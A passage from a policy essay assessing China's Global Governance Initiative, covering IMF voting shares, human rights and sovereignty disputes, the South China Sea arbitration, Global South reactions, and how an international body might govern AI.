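| China | 18% | 20% | 6% |
| Other emerging and developing economies | 23% | 40% | 34% |
| Advanced economies | 59% | 40% | 60% |

China has fewer votes than its output would justify, whether output is measured at market exchange rates or adjusted for price differences. Other developing countries have too few votes if output is adjusted for prices, but more than their output would justify at market exchange rates. They could reasonably answer that votes shouldn't depend on output, because they have most of the world's people and do most of the borrowing.

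China's interests and those of poorer countries also diverge over the remedy. The IMF's quota formula weights economic output at 50 percent, openness at 30 percent, the variability of trade and capital flows at 15 percent, and reserves at 5 percent. It then raises the result to the power of 0.95, which shrinks large shares relative to small ones. A country with 100 times another's score gets about 79 times the other's share.

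Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques calculate that if the IMF applied this formula strictly to all quotas, China's share of the votes would rise from 6.08 to 13.84 percent, but developing regions outside Asia would lose votes. The United States would fall to 13.99 percent, below the 15 percent it needs to block the biggest decisions alone. Changing the formula is one of those decisions, since it requires 85 percent of the votes (Boston University, 2025).

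Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques recommend a simpler formula that uses only output and variability and shrinks large shares more. It would raise China's quota by a large amount and other developing countries' quotas from 32 to 36 percent of the total, while keeping the American veto. Another option is to increase the basic votes, which every member gets in equal number. This would help small countries but reduce China's share.

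The IMF last agreed in 2010 to shift quota shares between members, and its current review is due to end in 2028. In April 2026, it published principles that call for narrowing the gaps in representation gradually while protecting the poorest members (IMF, 2026). *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank* (Vestergaard and Wade, 2025) finds that India and Indonesia, as well as China, are markedly underrepresented at the World Bank.

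Part of the case for giving China more votes is that it has already committed about $63 billion in supplementary funds to the IMF that earn it no votes. The Congressional Research Service also gives reasons for American reluctance, including reports that China pressed World Bank officials to improve its rating in an important publication. Even so, voting reform is the part of the GGI that best fits China's claim to be reforming the system from within, because the institutions admit the problem and anyone can check whether the votes change.

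### Human rights and sovereignty

Critics' most serious charge is that China invokes sovereignty to shield governments from scrutiny. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Wang called in May for an end to the "one-sided approach of placing human rights above sovereignty" and said that each country's people should judge their own human rights. His pledge in Xiong'an to "correct" global human rights governance fits this view.

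In August 2022, the UN's human rights office reported that China's detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. That October, the Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating the report. China broke no rule by voting with the majority, but the vote kept the UN's main human rights body from debating a UN finding of possible crimes against humanity. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, cites evidence from Emma Reilly, a former UN employee, that China has silenced discussion of sensitive subjects within the UN and manipulated its reports.

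Chinese officials reply that development is a human right too and that Western governments raise abuses selectively. They have a point. The General Assembly declared a right to development in 1986, and the United States cast the only vote against. It has also never ratified the UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights. China has ratified that covenant but not its companion on civil and political rights. According to 李, the experts China promised in Xiong'an to train will specialise in economic, social and cultural rights.

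But new schools do not make up for unfair trials. People can judge their own country's human rights only if they can criticise the government without being punished, which Chinese citizens often cannot do. The Group of Friends did not adopt Wang's wording on human rights. In its May communiqué, the group credited the UN with protecting and promoting them, though it also endorsed non-interference in other states' affairs.

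### Selective use of international law

China wants all countries to apply international law equally. *China's Claim to a New World Order* (Godehardt and Mayer, 2025), published by a German research institute, argues that China reinterprets the law to suit itself. After Russia invaded Ukraine, for example, Xi affirmed every state's territorial integrity but also asked countries to respect one another's "legitimate security concerns." The second principle gives Russia an excuse to violate the first. Chinese officials say both principles are part of one comprehensive policy.

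The South China Sea is a clearer test, because a tribunal has ruled on China's claims there. In 2013 the Philippines brought a case against China under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries have joined. In July 2016 the tribunal found that China's claim to historic rights to resources across most of the sea had no legal basis where it went beyond the rights the convention gives China. It also found that China had interfered with Philippine fishing and oil exploration. The ruling is binding under the convention, but China refused to take part in the case and calls the ruling null and void.

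China argues that the dispute was really about who owns the islands, which the convention does not cover, and about sea boundaries. In 2006 it had opted out of compulsory rulings on boundaries, as the convention allows. But the judges neither ruled on who owned the islands nor drew a boundary. The convention also lets a tribunal decide whether it has jurisdiction, and China in effect claimed the right to make that decision in its own case.

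Chinese officials also point out that the United States has never joined the convention. Washington also rejected the International Court of Justice's ruling when Nicaragua won a case against the United States in 1986. This supports China's complaint about double standards but does little to excuse China, which says in the GGI that major countries should set an example. In October, the Group of Friends asked states to settle disputes peacefully by means "of their own choice". The UN Charter has similar wording, and a government could cite it to refuse a court's jurisdiction. An AI treaty would face the same problem if independent judges found that a Chinese or American company had broken it and the company's government rejected the finding.

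### Are the principles too general to test?

Other critics say the GGI is too vague for anyone to tell whether a government is following it. A principle that almost any policy satisfies does not restrain anybody. Godehardt and Mayer see coherent ideas backed by hard national interests in Xi's initiatives, which others dismiss as "empty concepts". They think China gains influence by regularly bringing governments together and getting them to use its terms.

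The UN Charter set up a Security Council and specified how it votes, while the GGI has no comparable machinery. The Charter is arguably general too, since "sovereign equality" takes up very little of its text and states have argued about its meaning for eighty years.

Some of China's reform priorities are specific enough to test, such as shifting the IMF's quota shares and restoring the World Trade Organization's paralysed system for settling disputes. AI is one of the harder ones to test, since China has asked only for a widely agreed framework "soon".

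### Views from the Global South

Majueran (2026) gives the favourable view in *Why Global South is embracing the Global Governance Initiative*, a column for Xinhua. Majueran argues that many developing countries want cooperation but resent having little part in decisions that affect them. They also see powerful states respond differently to similar crises, depending on who their allies are. In Majueran's account, the GGI appeals to these countries because it would reform institutions rather than tear them down. Some of this resentment clearly doesn't come from Chinese diplomacy, since developing countries were complaining about their IMF votes long before 2025.

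Majueran also says that many of these countries see the GGI as a shared project rather than one country's strategy. That claim is harder to accept because China wrote the initiative, convened its supporters, hosted their May meeting and spoke for them in October.

Indian scholars are warier. In *China's Global Initiatives*, Jacob (2025) sees the initiatives as preparation for the collapse of international institutions and links China's confidence to the disorder caused by Trump. The Observer Research Foundation reports evidence that China attaches conditions to its UN donations, including limits on money for states with ties to Taiwan. India has its own reasons for suspicion, including its border dispute with China and its wish for a permanent Security Council seat.

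Several American allies have a different concern. South Korea's Asan Institute thinks China wants to use its influence in international organisations to reshape governance in its favour, according to a summary in Arunachal Times' *Beijing's White Paper*. China's criticism of alliances is especially worrying for South Korea, which depends on its alliance with the United States for defence against North Korea.

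Smaller countries can support some parts of the initiative and not others. Kenya, a founding member of the Group of Friends, can support more votes for African countries at the IMF and still keep its security ties with the United States.

### Companies, researchers and the pace of AI

The GGI texts leave some room for people outside government. In its white paper, the State Council Information Office says international bodies should draw on the strengths of non-governmental organisations, and the Group of Friends promised to engage with "relevant stakeholders". But states would still set the agenda and make the decisions.

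This could be a serious weakness in governing AI, because companies know more than most ministries about the strongest models, and outside researchers often find the flaws. Suppose a researcher in Nairobi discovers that a popular model will explain how to disable a water treatment plant. The developer might want to keep this quiet, and her government might depend on that developer for its public services. If only states can raise a problem, her finding may never reach an international body. Such a body could fix this by accepting reports directly from researchers, without giving them a vote.

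There are also good reasons to keep the final decision with governments. Companies would be judging their own products, and nobody elected the charities. Rich countries have most of the large AI companies and well-funded research groups, so giving these groups votes could leave Kenya with less influence than it has now.

Internet governance offers a partial alternative. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, coordinates the system of website names, and companies, engineers, users and governments take part in its work. China has long wanted governments to have a larger role in running the internet. But ICANN mostly settles technical questions that everyone needs settled. A similar body would find it much harder to stop a company from releasing a profitable AI model.

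Speed is a problem for any agreement among nearly 200 states. The UN's scientific panel on AI published its first report 22 months after member states agreed to create it. The panel cited a doubling every four to seven months in the length of software tasks AI can complete. At that pace, the tasks would have become roughly 9 to 45 times longer over those 22 months. A treaty with real duties would probably take longer than the report did.

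China could answer that hasty rules written by a few countries would not last. Countries can also agree slowly on a procedure and then use it quickly. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, members can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without ratifying a new agreement. If they try for consensus and fail, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed members can bind everyone.

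An AI treaty could use the same method to update the capability level at which a model needs testing. Each state would have to accept in advance that others might outvote it. This would be compatible with sovereign equality, since every state would be free to join or stay out, but China has not said whether it would agree to this for AI.
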